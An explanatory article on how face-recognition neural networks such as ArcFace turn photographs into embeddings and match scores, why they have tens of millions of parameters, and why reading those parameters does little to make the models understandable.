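# The size and opacity of face-recognition models, and what people can understand of them

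## How does a face-recognition model turn a photograph into a match?

Face recognition is the automatic comparison of faces in images, either to check that people are who they claim to be or to identify an unknown face. Phones use it to unlock, airports use it at passport gates, and police forces use it to search stored mugshots. Work on it began in the 1960s. Since 2014 most suppliers have rebuilt their products around neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters, or weights. A network for faces typically has tens of millions of them. An automatic procedure called training sets these numbers, rather than an engineer, and they have no labels to explain what each one does. What people can still find out about such a system depends a good deal on what it does with a photograph.

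### From pixels to 512 numbers

*Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, divides face-recognition software into a detector, a feature extractor and a comparator. At a passport gate, for example, the detector finds the traveller's face in the camera's picture. The software then rotates, crops and resizes the image so that the eyes, nose and mouth land in roughly the same places every time, a step called alignment. In *ArcFace*, the paper that introduced a widely copied training method, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018) used five points on each face for alignment and reduced the images to 112 × 112 pixels.

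The crop has only 12,544 pixels, compared with 12 million in a phone photograph of 3,000 × 4,000 pixels. The National Academies point out that hairs and skin pores disappear at this size. Forensic examiners who compare faces by eye want much larger images, because a mole that shows in one photograph and not in the other can clear a suspect. Such a mole is often not visible in the crop, so the examiner and the model work from different evidence even when they start from the same photograph.

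The feature extractor is the neural network. Each pixel of the crop consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the network takes in 37,632 numbers. The first layer multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products in many combinations, and passes each sum through a non-linear rule (one common rule replaces negative sums with zero). The second layer does the same to the output of the first, with its own weights, and so on through dozens of layers. When the outputs are displayed as images, the early ones show coarse patterns from the face, and the later ones become harder and harder to recognize.

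The model's last layer outputs a list of numbers, 512 of them in ArcFace, called an embedding, or a template once it is stored. The system then compares only embeddings. No single number in an embedding represents a part of the face such as the nose. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) describes the embedding as a blend of every visible cue, from scars to expression to age, and calls the result highly discriminative but opaque. Besides identifying a person, a template can leak their sex, and with some effort an attacker can turn it back into an image that resembles the original face.

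### The score and the threshold

The comparator is simpler than the steps before it. It takes two embeddings and computes a similarity score, a single number that measures how close they are. Developers usually keep the exact method secret, but a common choice is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, with each treated as an arrow in a 512-dimensional space.

Three dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the passport photograph has the embedding A = (1, 2, 2) and the photograph from the gate has the embedding B = (1, 4, 8). Multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results gives 1×1 + 2×4 + 2×8 = 25. The length of A is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, and the length of B is √(1 + 16 + 64) = 9. The cosine is 25 / (3 × 9), or about 0.93, which corresponds to an angle of about 22 degrees. Two arrows in the same direction would have a cosine of 1, and two at right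 angles would have a cosine of 0. If a stranger's photograph has the embedding C = (2, −1, 2), also of length 3, its cosine with A is 4/9, or about 0.44.

A score counts as a match if it is above a threshold, which a person chooses. At a threshold of 0.90, the gate opens for the traveller and stays shut for the stranger. With the same photographs, network and embeddings but a threshold of 0.95, it stays shut for both, so the system wrongly rejects the traveller, which is a false non-match. At 0.40 it opens for both, and the stranger gets in on a false match. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate (the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly calls a match) and raises the false non-match rate (the share of comparisons between photographs of the same person that it wrongly rejects).

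The people who pick the threshold often didn't build the model. Akbari's *Facial Recognition Technologies 101* outlines a police system in which one company supplies an engine that outputs only a score, a second company builds the engine into a larger product, and the police department and the second company choose the configuration together.

### Checking one face and searching millions

A passport gate performs one-to-one verification, comparing two images to check whether they show the same person. One-to-many search compares a single image, the probe, with a gallery of stored templates. The software then sorts the gallery by score and returns the closest candidates, with any names or records linked to them.

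A search can also use a threshold. A casino looking for known card sharps would want one, since most of its customers are not in the gallery. Criminal investigations usually do without. According to the National Academies, the system there returns a ranked list of candidates whether or not the wanted person is in the gallery, and a human reviewer decides. Investigators use such lists because the right person can be worth finding even below many wrong candidates. In one test on a badly blurred photograph, with a gallery of 12 million, nearly every algorithm failed, but one ranked the right person 16th and another ranked them 42nd.

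Family resemblance can cause a different kind of error. Another demonstration put a woman's photograph in a gallery with 12 million unrelated faces and used her sister's photograph as the probe. Every algorithm tested returned the woman as the closest candidate. They correctly ranked the most similar face first, but treating that result as an identification would confuse one sister with the other.

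A score of 0.93 does not mean a 93% chance that two photographs show the same person, partly because the scale is arbitrary. Some developers report scores from 0 to 1, and others from 0 to 100, 0 to 19,000, 2 to 3, or 0.6 to 0.9, where 0.93 cannot occur. No standard governs how scores are distributed within these ranges.

Even on a common scale, a score would not give the chance that two images show the same person, because that chance depends on facts that are not in the images. Suppose that one comparison in a million between different people scores 0.93 or higher. At a passport gate, an impostor with one stolen passport gets one comparison, and so has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring that high. If police search 12 million mugshots for someone whose picture is not among them, about twelve strangers will score that high on average, and the chance that any of them is the person in the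 photograph is zero. Turning a score into a probability requires knowing at least how often strangers reach that score, how often two images of the same person do, and how likely it was beforehand that the right person was in the gallery.

A low score is weak evidence that two photographs show different people, because a blurred photograph of the same person can score as low as a sharp photograph of someone else.

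### How training sets the parameters

A parameter is one of the numbers inside a network that determine what it computes. Before training, the parameters are random, and so are the embeddings. Training adjusts the parameters using a very large number of labelled examples. The largest training set that Deng and colleagues refined themselves had 5.8 million images of 85,000 people, with each image labelled by who was in it.

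During training, the network has an extra final layer that holds a list of 512 numbers for each of the 85,000 people in the training set. Each list is a direction in the same space as the embeddings and acts as a centre for that person's photographs. The network is trained to classify photographs by person, so that each photograph's embedding lies closer to the right person's centre than to any other. The angle between an embedding and its correct centre is around 90 degrees at the start of training, meaning that the two are unrelated, and around 30 degrees by the end.

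A formula called the loss measures how far the network is from getting this right. In an ordinary version, each centre receives the value s·cos(θ), where θ is the angle between that centre and the embedding, and s is a fixed scaling factor, 64 in ArcFace. The loss is small when the right person's value is well above everyone else's. Deng and colleagues changed one term. For the right person, and only for the right person, the value becomes

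s·cos(θ + m)

where m is a margin of 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. In words, the calculation treats every photograph as if it lay 29 degrees further from its own person's centre than it really does.

Suppose a photograph lies 30 degrees from its own centre and 45 degrees from the nearest rival. Without the margin, the right person's value is 64 × cos 30°, about 55, against 45 for the rival. The classification is correct and the loss is close to zero, so training has almost nothing left to correct. With the margin, the right person's value falls to 64 × cos 58.6°, about 33. The rival is now ahead and the loss is about 12. Training keeps pulling the photograph towards its own centre and away from the rival's until the gap exceeds the margin. Photographs of the same person end up close together, and the space between different people's groups makes a threshold workable later. Newer methods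 vary the margin with image quality, since a fixed margin can do harm on bad photographs, but losses of this family still lead the field in the survey by Kim and colleagues.

To correct the model, the training program uses calculus to find the direction in which a slight change to each parameter would reduce the loss. It moves every parameter a little in that direction, then repeats the process with the next batch of photographs. Deng and colleagues used batches of 512 and ran 180,000 steps on their large set, or roughly sixteen passes through all the images.

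People chose the photographs, the design of the network, the scaling factor and the margin. The ArcFace team tried several margins and found that 0.5 worked best. But nobody chose the value of any single parameter or gave one a meaning. Each parameter reached its final value through 180,000 small adjustments, each of which depended on the values of all the other parameters at the time.

After training, engineers discard the final layer, which contains the 85,000 centres, and keep the part that turns a face into an embedding. That part also works on people who were not in the training set, almost certainly including the traveller at the gate.

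### Bledsoe's twenty distances

Woodrow Bledsoe built an early face-recognition system between 1964 and 1966, working with Helen Chan and Charles Bisson at a small company in Palo Alto. It compared faces using measurements with ordinary names. According to a University of Texas memorial reprinted in History of Information's *Woodrow Bledsoe Originates Automated Facial Recognition*, an operator used a graphics tablet to mark points on a photograph, such as the centres of the pupils, the corners of the eyes and the point of the widow's peak. The computer used these points to calculate 20 distances, such as the width of the mouth and the distance between the pupils. It then compared them with the distances on file for each known person and returned the closest records.

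Tilting or turning the head changes the distances measured in a photograph, so the program first estimated the head's angle and corrected for it. The correction used a standard three-dimensional head that Bledsoe derived from measurements of seven people. A critic who thought seven people were too few could point to the exact step in the calculation that this affected. If the system matched two different men, someone could measure both photographs with a ruler and find out which distances had caused the error.

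The method required a lot of labour. Operators got through about 40 pictures an hour, so a gallery of 12 million would take them 300,000 hours. The larger ArcFace network needs 15.4 milliseconds for each face once it is aligned, or a little over two days for the same gallery. According to the memorial, the computer consistently beat people at the same task in later experiments on more than 2,000 photographs. A memorial is a sympathetic source, but the idea clearly had merit.

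Face recognition had moved away from named measurements well before neural networks came into use. By 1991 researchers could summarise a face of 4,096 pixels in about 100 values derived statistically from a set of training faces, and those values were not widths or distances either. The change after 2014 was in scale. Akbari draws a general contrast between systems in which experts write the knowledge as rules that a person can read and neural networks, which store it in trained parameters.

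### Three ways to be opaque

The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in a 2016 article that much of the later literature builds on, and *Data over dialogue* (2025) summarises them. The first is deliberate concealment, in which a developer keeps the training data, the code or other components inside the organisation. The second is a lack of technical literacy, because most people cannot read code or follow the mathematics. The third is a mismatch between a learned model's optimisation over a huge number of dimensions and the way people reason and assign meanings.

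The second kind matters in a courtroom, but training or an expert witness can reduce it, and later chapters mostly leave it aside. They use the other two, called opacity by secrecy and opacity by scale. Expertise does not remove opacity by scale. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that even people with all the necessary competence may be unable to examine a whole model because it has too many connections and weights.

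Opacity from secrecy and opacity from scale call for different remedies. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates for US courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend. COMPAS is a fairly simple statistical model kept as a trade secret, and Rost thinks forced disclosure would deal with its opacity. Rost argues that even full access to the weights would not do the same for the most capable AI systems, but offers this as a hypothesis, based on six cases and one person's ratings. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) argues that secrecy can be hard to solve, while systems that explain their own outputs could address opacity from scale. These views can be reconciled. Disclosure is the obvious remedy for secrecy, but the owner may refuse it. Explanations help with scale only if they are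 good, which experiments have to test.

A face-recognition system can be opaque because it is secret or because its workings are hard to interpret, and either can occur without the other. An unnamed intelligence agency paid for Bledsoe's work and little of it was published, so outsiders in 1966 could not examine it, but anyone with the file could have followed it step by step. Deng and colleagues released their refined training data, code, trained models and training logs. Anyone can download an ArcFace network and print every parameter, but they still won't know what the seventh number in an embedding stands for.

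## Why does such a model have tens of millions of parameters?

The larger ArcFace network has about 65 million parameters (65.132 million in *face-recognition-resnet100-arcface-onnx*, OpenVINO's specification of a downloadable copy). At four bytes each, they fill a file of about 260 megabytes, which is small enough for a phone. Training sets the parameters' values, but engineers fix their number beforehand by choosing how many layers the network will have and how wide each one will be. A person can therefore use a calculator to check why the network has that many parameters, but not why they have the values they do.

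### Published counts

Kim and colleagues give parameter counts for four common networks. Two are IResNets, convolutional networks that slide small filters across the image. One of these, IResNet101, is the larger ArcFace network under a slightly different name. The other two are vision transformers (ViTs), which cut the image into square patches and let every patch influence the calculation for every other.

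A few published face networks are larger. One of the biggest is LVFace-L, a vision transformer that You, Li and colleagues developed at the technology company ByteDance and described in *LVFace* (2025). *LVFace ONNX Weights for Python*, Mowshon's unofficial copy of the released files, lists the model's size as 1,022,938,188 bytes, which is about 256 million parameters at four bytes each.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Operations per face (billions) |
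|---|---|---|
| IResNet50 | 43.59 | 12.62 |
| IResNet101 | 65.15 | 24.19 |
| ViT Small | 95.95 | 17.42 |
| ViT Base | 114.87 | 24.83 |
| LVFace-L | about 256 (from file size) | – |

Models with the same name can have different numbers of parameters. The "ViT-S" that Chettaoui, Ozgur and colleagues (2026) trained for faces in *Vision Transformers for Face Recognition Need More Registers* has 76.02 million, about 20 million fewer than the ViT-S in the table.

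More parameters do not always mean more computation per photograph. ViT Small has 50% more parameters than IResNet101 but needs fewer operations. The network in *FaceMoE* (Narayan and Patel, 2026) is designed to add parameters without adding as much computation. Some of its layers contain three alternative sub-networks, and each patch of the image passes through only two of them. The network has 2.17 times the capacity of the ordinary version and uses 1.66 times the computation.

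Two early neural networks for faces, DeepFace (2014) and FaceNet (2015), came close to human accuracy on the benchmarks of the time. DeepFace was trained on 4 million photographs of 4,000 people, and FaceNet's design came from GoogLeNet, a network for recognising everyday objects. Over the following years, designers cropped faces more tightly and cut the input from as much as 256 × 256 pixels to 112 × 112, so the large parameter counts of current networks have little to do with image size.

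### Where the parameters sit

In an IResNet, each filter in the first layer covers a square of 3 × 3 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, one filter needs 27 weights. The layer has 64 filters, which makes

3 × 3 × 3 × 64 = 1,728 parameters.

Each filter produces one number at every position in the image, and the 64 results at a position are its channels. The next layer's filters take in all 64 channels instead of three colours. Further on, the network has 512 channels, and a layer that takes in 512 and puts out 512 needs

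3 × 3 × 512 × 512 = 2,359,296 parameters.

That is 1,365 times as many as in the first layer, though the filters still cover only 3 × 3 positions. The growth comes entirely from the number of channels, because each output channel has separate weights for every input channel.

As the channels increase, the grid of positions shrinks, from 112 × 112 at the start to 7 × 7 at the end. The network then strings the remaining 7 × 7 × 512 values into one list of 25,088 numbers, and a final layer turns this list into the embedding. The final layer is fully connected, meaning that each of the 512 outputs has a weight for each of the 25,088 inputs:

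7 × 7 × 512 × 512 = 12,845,056 parameters.

This one layer holds about a fifth of the network's parameters, and the same arithmetic accounts for nearly all the rest. Between the first and last layers, the 100-layer version has 49 blocks, each with two layers of 3 × 3 filters.

| Part of the network | Channels | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 3 to 64 | 1,728 |
| 3 blocks | 64 | 0.23 million |
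| 13 blocks | 128 | 3.77 million |
| 30 blocks | 256 | 35.13 million |
| 3 blocks | 512 | 13.11 million |
| Final layer | 512 at each of 49 positions | 12.85 million |

These add up to 65.07 million. Small scaling factors and offsets attached to the layers make up the remaining tens of thousands. More than half of the parameters are in the middle of the network, because the designers repeated one block there 30 times.

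The final layer could be much smaller if the IResNet averaged the 49 positions first, as the general-purpose ResNet it derives from does. A 512-number embedding would then need only 512 × 512 = 262,144 weights. Kim and colleagues note that joining the positions end to end instead helps a network learn distances between faces. A plausible reason is that the faces are aligned, so the eyes always land in roughly the same part of the grid, and separate weights for each position let the network process an eye differently from a chin.

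About half of the 76 million parameters in ViT-S, a vision transformer that Chettaoui and colleagues trained for face recognition, are in a single layer. The model cuts the photograph into patches of 9 × 9 pixels, and 12 whole patches fit along each side, or 144 in all. It turns each patch into 512 numbers. The layer that combines these into an embedding of 512 numbers therefore has 144 × 512 × 512 = 37,748,736 weights.

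A layer can have many parameters and still do little of the model's computation. The first layer applies its 1,728 weights at 12,544 positions, which takes about 21.7 million multiplications. The final layer has over 7,000 times as many weights but uses each one once, so it takes only 12.8 million.

### The classification head

Engineers call the training-only layer of centres, one for each person, the classification head. You and colleagues write it as a table with one column of weights per person, so its size is the length of the embedding multiplied by the number of people. For ArcFace's 85,000 people, that comes to 43.5 million parameters. WebFace42M, the largest training set that Kim and colleagues list, has about 2 million people:

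2,000,000 × 512 = 1,024,000,000 parameters.

The head is then almost sixteen times the size of the IResNet101 it helps to train, and it alone takes up about 4 gigabytes. To save memory and time, developers often compare each photograph with only a sample of the other people's centres. A method by You et al. uses a tenth of them in the early stages of training and all of them in the last.

Even in a very small system, the head can have more parameters than the network. In a 2023 competition for compact face models, a team from the University of Ljubljana trained a network of 170,000 parameters on photographs of 8,631 people, with embeddings of 128 numbers. The head needed 1.1 million parameters. As is usual, the team removed it before testing, according to *EFaR 2023*, the report on the competition (Kolf, Boutros and colleagues, 2023).

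The head may also explain why Kim and colleagues write of face-recognition architectures with billions of parameters, although none of their four parameter counts exceeds 115 million. A network in training on the largest public dataset can realistically have a billion parameters, but the part that goes into a product is much smaller.

### What the size buys

A face network has to turn a passport photograph and a blurred, badly lit side view of the same person taken ten years later into nearly the same 512 numbers, while giving clearly different numbers to two sisters photographed in the same room. Pose, light, expression, age, glasses and image quality all affect the pixels, and several often change at once. Bledsoe wrote an explicit correction for the angle of the head, but nobody has written one for all of these factors. Training therefore has to find a calculation that handles them all,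 and a network with more parameters can represent more complicated calculations.

Extra parameters are useful only if there are enough photographs to train them. CASIA-WebFace, a public training set from 2014, has half a million images of 10,000 people, while WebFace42M, from 2021, has 42 million images. On IJB-C, a hard benchmark made from photographs and video of 3,531 people, the best published network trained on CASIA-WebFace accepts 89.84% of same-person comparisons at a false match rate of one in 10,000. The best one trained on WebFace42M accepts 97.99%, which reduces the false non-match rate from about 10% to 2%.

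Losses and network designs improved over the same years, so the extra photographs don't explain all of the improvement. Kim and colleagues also report results that keep the network (a ResNet101) and the training method the same and vary only the training images. The network accepts 97.22% with 4 million images, 97.58% with 12 million and 97.82% with 42 million. *Efficient, Validation-Free Intrinsic Quality Estimation for Large-Scale Face Recognition Datasets* (2026) reports a steeper rise on a different measure of accuracy, from 90.36% to 94.37% to 96.26%. In both cases accuracy improves less with the second increase in images than with the first, and Kim and colleagues see the gains levelling off at around 42 million images.

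Adding parameters beyond the first few tens of millions improves accuracy even less. With the same method and all 42 million images, a ResNet200, which has about twice as many layers as a ResNet101, accepts 97.97% of the 19,557 same-person comparisons in IJB-C, against 97.82% for the ResNet101. That is a difference of about 29 comparisons. Chettaoui and colleagues trained two vision transformers on the same 5.8 million photographs. Their ViT-B has 113.83 million parameters, 38 million more than their ViT-S, and accepts 96.77% against 96.74%, a difference of about six comparisons. At a stricter threshold of one false match in 100,000, the smaller network did better, with 94.14% against 93.32%. *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition* (2026), which compares 180 trained models, also finds that deeper networks reduce errors only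 slightly once the number of people in the training set is fixed.

Benchmark scores at strict thresholds may also overstate accuracy. Developers collect both training and test photographs from the web, so the same people can appear in both. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) reports that such overlap can inflate accuracy at low false match rates by an order of magnitude. This makes a gain of a tenth of a percentage point hard to trust.

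Designers accept the size anyway because the models still run quickly. On a consumer graphics card, IResNet50 processes over 1,400 faces a second and ViT Base about 640. A border agency wouldn't notice the difference. A gain of 0.15 percentage points, if real, would spare 1,500 people in every million a false rejection on photographs as difficult as those in IJB-C.

### What small networks give up

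A face network can work with far fewer than tens of millions of parameters, at least on easy photographs. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) is an older benchmark of mostly good-quality web photographs, arranged in 6,000 pairs, half of which show the same person. MobileFaceNet, a network for phones that is 60 times smaller than IResNet100, scores 99.55% on LFW, against 99.83% for IResNet100. This means MobileFaceNet gets 27 pairs wrong and IResNet100 about 10.

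LFW has only 3,000 pairs of different people, though, so it cannot measure rare false matches. A system that wrongly matched one such pair in 10,000 would probably make no false matches on LFW. IJB-C has 15.6 million comparisons between different people, enough to test much stricter thresholds. The table below uses results collected by Kolf and colleagues. Its last four columns give the percentage of same-person comparisons in IJB-C that each network accepts at a given false match rate.

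| Network | Parameters (millions) | LFW accuracy (%) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-100, ArcFace | 65.2 | 99.82 | 98.31 | 97.43 | 96.25 | 93.93 |
| EdgeFace-S | 3.65 | 99.78 | 98.49 | 97.42 | 95.63 | 92.42 |
| EdgeFace-XS | 1.77 | 99.68 | 98.24 | 96.92 | 94.78 | 90.80 |
| SAM-MFaceNet | 1.10 | 99.55 | 97.86 | 95.98 | 93.07 | 87.83 |
| ShuffleNetV2 x0.5 | 0.17 | 97.72 | 91.75 | 73.82 | 38.57 | 4.68 |

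At a false match rate of one in 100, EdgeFace-XS performs almost as well as a network 37 times its size. At one in 100,000, it is three points behind. Despite scoring 97.72% on LFW, the smallest network rejects 95% of genuine comparisons at the strictest setting. Kolf and colleagues report that even the best networks with under 2 million parameters perform much worse at one in a million. The competition's overall leader, with about 4 million parameters, accepted 86.38% of genuine comparisons at that rate.

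The teams used different training photographs and losses, so the rows don't isolate the effect of size, and small differences between them mean little. Kolf and colleagues give two figures for ResNet-100 with ArcFace at one in 10,000, 96.25% and 95.60%, taken from different earlier publications. The Ljubljana team's largest entry had 4.97 million parameters but accepted only 80.92% at that setting, far below EdgeFace-XS, which has about a third as many parameters. That team used an older training set and an ordinary loss without a margin, so size alone cannot explain why its smallest network did so badly.

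A fairer comparison for EdgeFace-XS is with a much larger network, a ResNet101, trained on the same 12 million photographs. Kim and colleagues report that the ResNet101 correctly accepts 97.58% of same-person comparisons when it wrongly accepts one in 10,000 different-person comparisons. It therefore wrongly rejects 2.42% of same-person comparisons, while EdgeFace-XS rejects 5.22%, roughly twice as many.

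The gap is wider on very poor images. The photographs in TinyFace, a benchmark of faces cropped from crowd scenes, average 20 × 16 pixels. In a one-to-many search there, ResNet-100 ranked the right person first 71.11% of the time and EdgeFace-XS 58.77%, even though the ResNet had trained on a third as many photographs. Even here, more parameters do not guarantee a better result, since a different ResNet-100 scored 63.68%, slightly less than one of the competition entries with 2.1 million parameters.

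The extra errors fall unevenly across groups. Kolf and colleagues also tested the networks on Racial Faces in the Wild, a benchmark with separate sets of pairs labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. EdgeFace-XS got 6.65% of the Asian pairs and 3.05% of the Caucasian pairs wrong, while one ResNet-100, a larger network, got 1.40% and 0.40% wrong. The gap between the two groups was smaller for the ResNet-100 (1.0 percentage point against 3.6), but the ratio was higher (3.5 to 1 against 2.2 to 1). Whether the larger network counts as fairer therefore depends on which measure is used.

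Small networks are therefore a reasonable choice for unlocking a phone, where the software compares a close-up of the person holding it with the owner's template, but a worse choice for searching police records. In a search of 12 million mugshots, a false match rate of one in 100,000 would return about 120 strangers. Investigators who want short candidate lists therefore need strict thresholds, where small networks lose the most accuracy. Developers still work on small networks for mobile devices, such as *FaceLiVTv2* (2026), whose four versions have between 2.9 and 8.52 million parameters.

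Large networks probably also have some parameters they don't need. Compression methods such as pruning rely on this, deleting filters whose removal barely affects accuracy. The embedding may also be longer than necessary. Kim and colleagues cite research finding that faces differ along far fewer than 512 dimensions, and FaceNet performed better with 128 numbers than with 512. Shortening an IResNet's embedding to 128 numbers would cut its final layer from 12.8 million parameters to 3.2 million.

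### Commercial systems

All these counts come from published research, and vendors seldom release theirs. Kim and colleagues point out that the systems vendors sell to governments can run several networks on the same photograph and combine the results, which academic researchers rarely do. Three networks the size of IResNet101 would have 195 million parameters in total, not counting the separate network that finds the face. Commercial templates vary too, since they may hold several embeddings along with data on image quality.

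The academic figures are therefore only a rough guide to the software behind a particular passport gate or police search, which could have 2 million parameters or several hundred million. This uncertainty comes from the vendor's secrecy rather than the model's size, and the vendor could end it by publishing the parameter count.

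## Could a person read the parameters, and would it help?

IResNet101, the larger ArcFace network, has 65.15 million parameters. A person who read one every second without stopping would need 65,150,000 / 86,400 = 754 days. Working eight hours a day, 250 days a year, they would need about nine years. A thousand people could split the list and finish in 18 hours, but each would have read only a thousandth of it.

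Doing the model's calculations by hand would take far longer than reading its parameters. Kim and colleagues estimate that processing one photograph takes 24.19 billion operations, which would take a person about 767 years at one operation per second. Most people would be much slower, since each parameter is a decimal with about seven significant digits and few people can multiply two such numbers in under a minute.

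The comparator is much easier to work through by hand. If both embeddings have a length of 1, their cosine takes 512 multiplications and 511 additions, or about 17 minutes at the same rate. An expert witness could check by hand that two embeddings give the reported score, but would have to take the 1,024 numbers in them on trust.

At one parameter per second, reading a smaller network such as EdgeFace-XS, which has 1.77 million parameters, would take 20 days without a break, or about twelve weeks of office hours. A person could read them all and still be unable to say why the network matches one pair of photographs and not another.

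### What a reader can hold in mind

One obstacle is short-term memory. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, Cowan (2001) treats this as a rough estimate and argues from a wide range of data that the real limit is three to five.

One common test flashes an array of coloured squares, blanks the screen and shows the array again, sometimes with one colour changed. Cowan's formula for the number of squares a person retained is

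k = N × (hits + correct rejections − 1),

where N is the number of squares, hits are the share of changes the person notices, and correct rejections are the share of unchanged squares the person recognises as unchanged. With eight squares, 70% hits and 80% correct rejections, k is 8 × 0.5 = 4.

Other research groups using other tasks still estimate working memory capacity at six or seven units. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, compared the squares test with one of these tasks and concluded that both draw on the same capacity. The average on the other task was only one unit higher, which they suggest is because the procedure of the squares test itself takes up a unit. The difference hardly matters for a face network, because in a layer that takes in 512 channels, each output value is a sum of 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 products.

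These limits apply to chunks, though, and a chunk can be large. A reader of English takes in "passport photograph" as one or two items rather than 18 letters, which is how people who can hold about four items in mind can follow a novel. Chunking works because the reader already knows the words, so it doesn't help with a column of 4,608 decimals, which contains no words.

### Two tests for a readable model

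Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, replaced the loose idea of an understandable model with more definite tests, two of which apply here. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For instance, a step in a medical decision tree might read "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150", which a doctor can discuss without the rest of the tree.

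Both tests are still in use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

Bledsoe's system, with its 20 named distances, does well on both. IResNet101 fails the simulatability test. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but someone who worked on a single photograph day and night for a year would finish about 0.13% of the calculation.

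Lipton points out that even a simple kind of model, such as a linear model with many inputs or a deep decision tree, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Even a parameter with a clear label can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, because people at high risk are more likely to get vaccinated.

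A face network also fails the decomposability test. The number of parameters has little to do with this, since even a network with six parameters has the same problem.

### A network with six parameters

A hidden unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. If the sum is negative, the unit replaces it with zero. It then passes the result on, multiplied by another weight. The two networks below each have two inputs, two hidden units and one output.

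| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1, weights in | 2, −1 | 1, 1 |
| Unit 1, weight out | 3 | −2 |
| Unit 2, weights in | 1, 1 | 2, −1 |
| Unit 2, weight out | −2 | 3 |

Suppose the inputs are 3 and 1. In network A, unit 1 gives 2×3 − 1×1 = 5 and unit 2 gives 1×3 + 1×1 = 4, so the output is 3×5 − 2×4 = 7. In network B, unit 1 gives 4 and unit 2 gives 5, so the output is −2×4 + 3×5 = 7. The two networks give the same output for every other input as well, because B is A with its units in the opposite order. Yet someone comparing the two lists of parameters position by position would find that all six differ.

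*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general rule. A layer's contribution is a sum over its units, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Two units have two orderings. A layer of 512 units has

512! = 512 × 511 × 510 × … × 1

orderings, a number with 1,167 digits. Every one of them gives a different list of parameters and exactly the same outputs. *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (2023) adds that the counts for separate layers multiply, so two such layers have 512! × 512! orderings between them.

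The size of a weight can be arbitrary too. If the weights into unit 1 of network A are multiplied by 10, to 20 and −10, and its weight out is divided by 10, to 0.3, the unit gives 50 instead of 5, and 0.3 × 50 is still 15. This works for any positive factor, provided the network uses a rule such as replacing negative sums with zero. A reader who assumed that the largest weights were the important ones could therefore be wrong.

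In networks built from image filters, channels correspond to units, and *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) notes that engineers can likewise reorder them without changing what the network computes. But shuffling the nine positions inside a 3 × 3 filter does change the computation, as *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) points out, so the layout within a filter carries information.

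A network could also output the numbers in its embeddings in a different order and produce the same scores. The passport and gate photographs from the earlier example had embeddings of (1, 2, 2) and (1, 4, 8). Moving the first number to the end of each gives (2, 2, 1) and (4, 8, 1), and the products still add up to 25. "The seventh number in the embedding" therefore refers only to a place in a list.

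This argument shows only that a reader can learn very little from a parameter's position and size. The units themselves may still be meaningful, because a unit that moves with all its weights does the same job in its new place.

A parameter's effect also depends on the other parameters. With inputs of 1 and 3, the first unit of network A has a sum of 2×1 − 1×3 = −1, which becomes zero, and the output is −8. Changing the unit's outgoing weight from 3 to 300 would leave the output at −8. With inputs of 3 and 1, the same change would raise the output from 7 to 1,492. To know what that weight does, a person needs to know the unit's other weights and the input. In IResNet101, the inputs to a late layer depend on tens of millions of earlier weights.

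### Large programs are long too

An operating system can have tens of millions of lines of code. No engineer has read them all, yet nobody concludes that operating systems are beyond human understanding. It is fair to ask, then, why the number of parameters in a face-recognition model should put it beyond human understanding.

The operating system differs from the parameters because people wrote it in parts, named the parts and decided what each should do. People write the ordinary code in a face-recognition product the same way. If the cropped faces come out crooked, an engineer can find the function that rotates the image, read it and test it on a tilted face, while ignoring the rest of the product.

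A network also has parts, such as the 49 blocks of IResNet101, but nobody decided what the twentieth block should output for a given photograph, so an engineer has no correct answer to test it against. This also makes repairs harder. Every weight in the first layer acts on the whole of every photograph, so changing one to fix a single false match would also shift other people's embeddings, and the operator would have to recompute the stored templates.

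Hand-written programs can still be hard to follow when they run. The philosophical debate about opacity in computing began with simulations, such as climate models, whose equations and code scientists had written themselves.

### Epistemic opacity

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know every element of it that matters for knowing or justifying the result. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. Humphreys argues that most simulations are opaque in practice because they involve more calculations than any person or group could reproduce.

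Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who said that a computer tracking every molecule in a glass of water would produce "a mountain of computer tape" from which nobody could pick out the turbulence or the temperature. Similarly, a complete record of a face network's 24 billion operations would include no explanation of why two faces matched.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that the definition leaves open which elements are relevant. If the elements are large, a simulation has few of them and scientists may know them all. If they are as small as single additions, it is doubtful that each one matters. The same dilemma arises with face recognition. "Align, embed, compare, apply the threshold" is a complete list of steps that anyone can learn, while a single multiplication inside the network is clear but explains nothing about how the network works.

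Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition suits face recognition better because it addresses what a rejected traveller would ask, which is why the system rejected them. It also allows for degrees, so Bledsoe's system can count as less opaque than ArcFace. And it leaves open whether the opacity is permanent. Nobody will ever check 24 billion operations by hand, but somebody might find a shorter explanation of why they produce a particular score.

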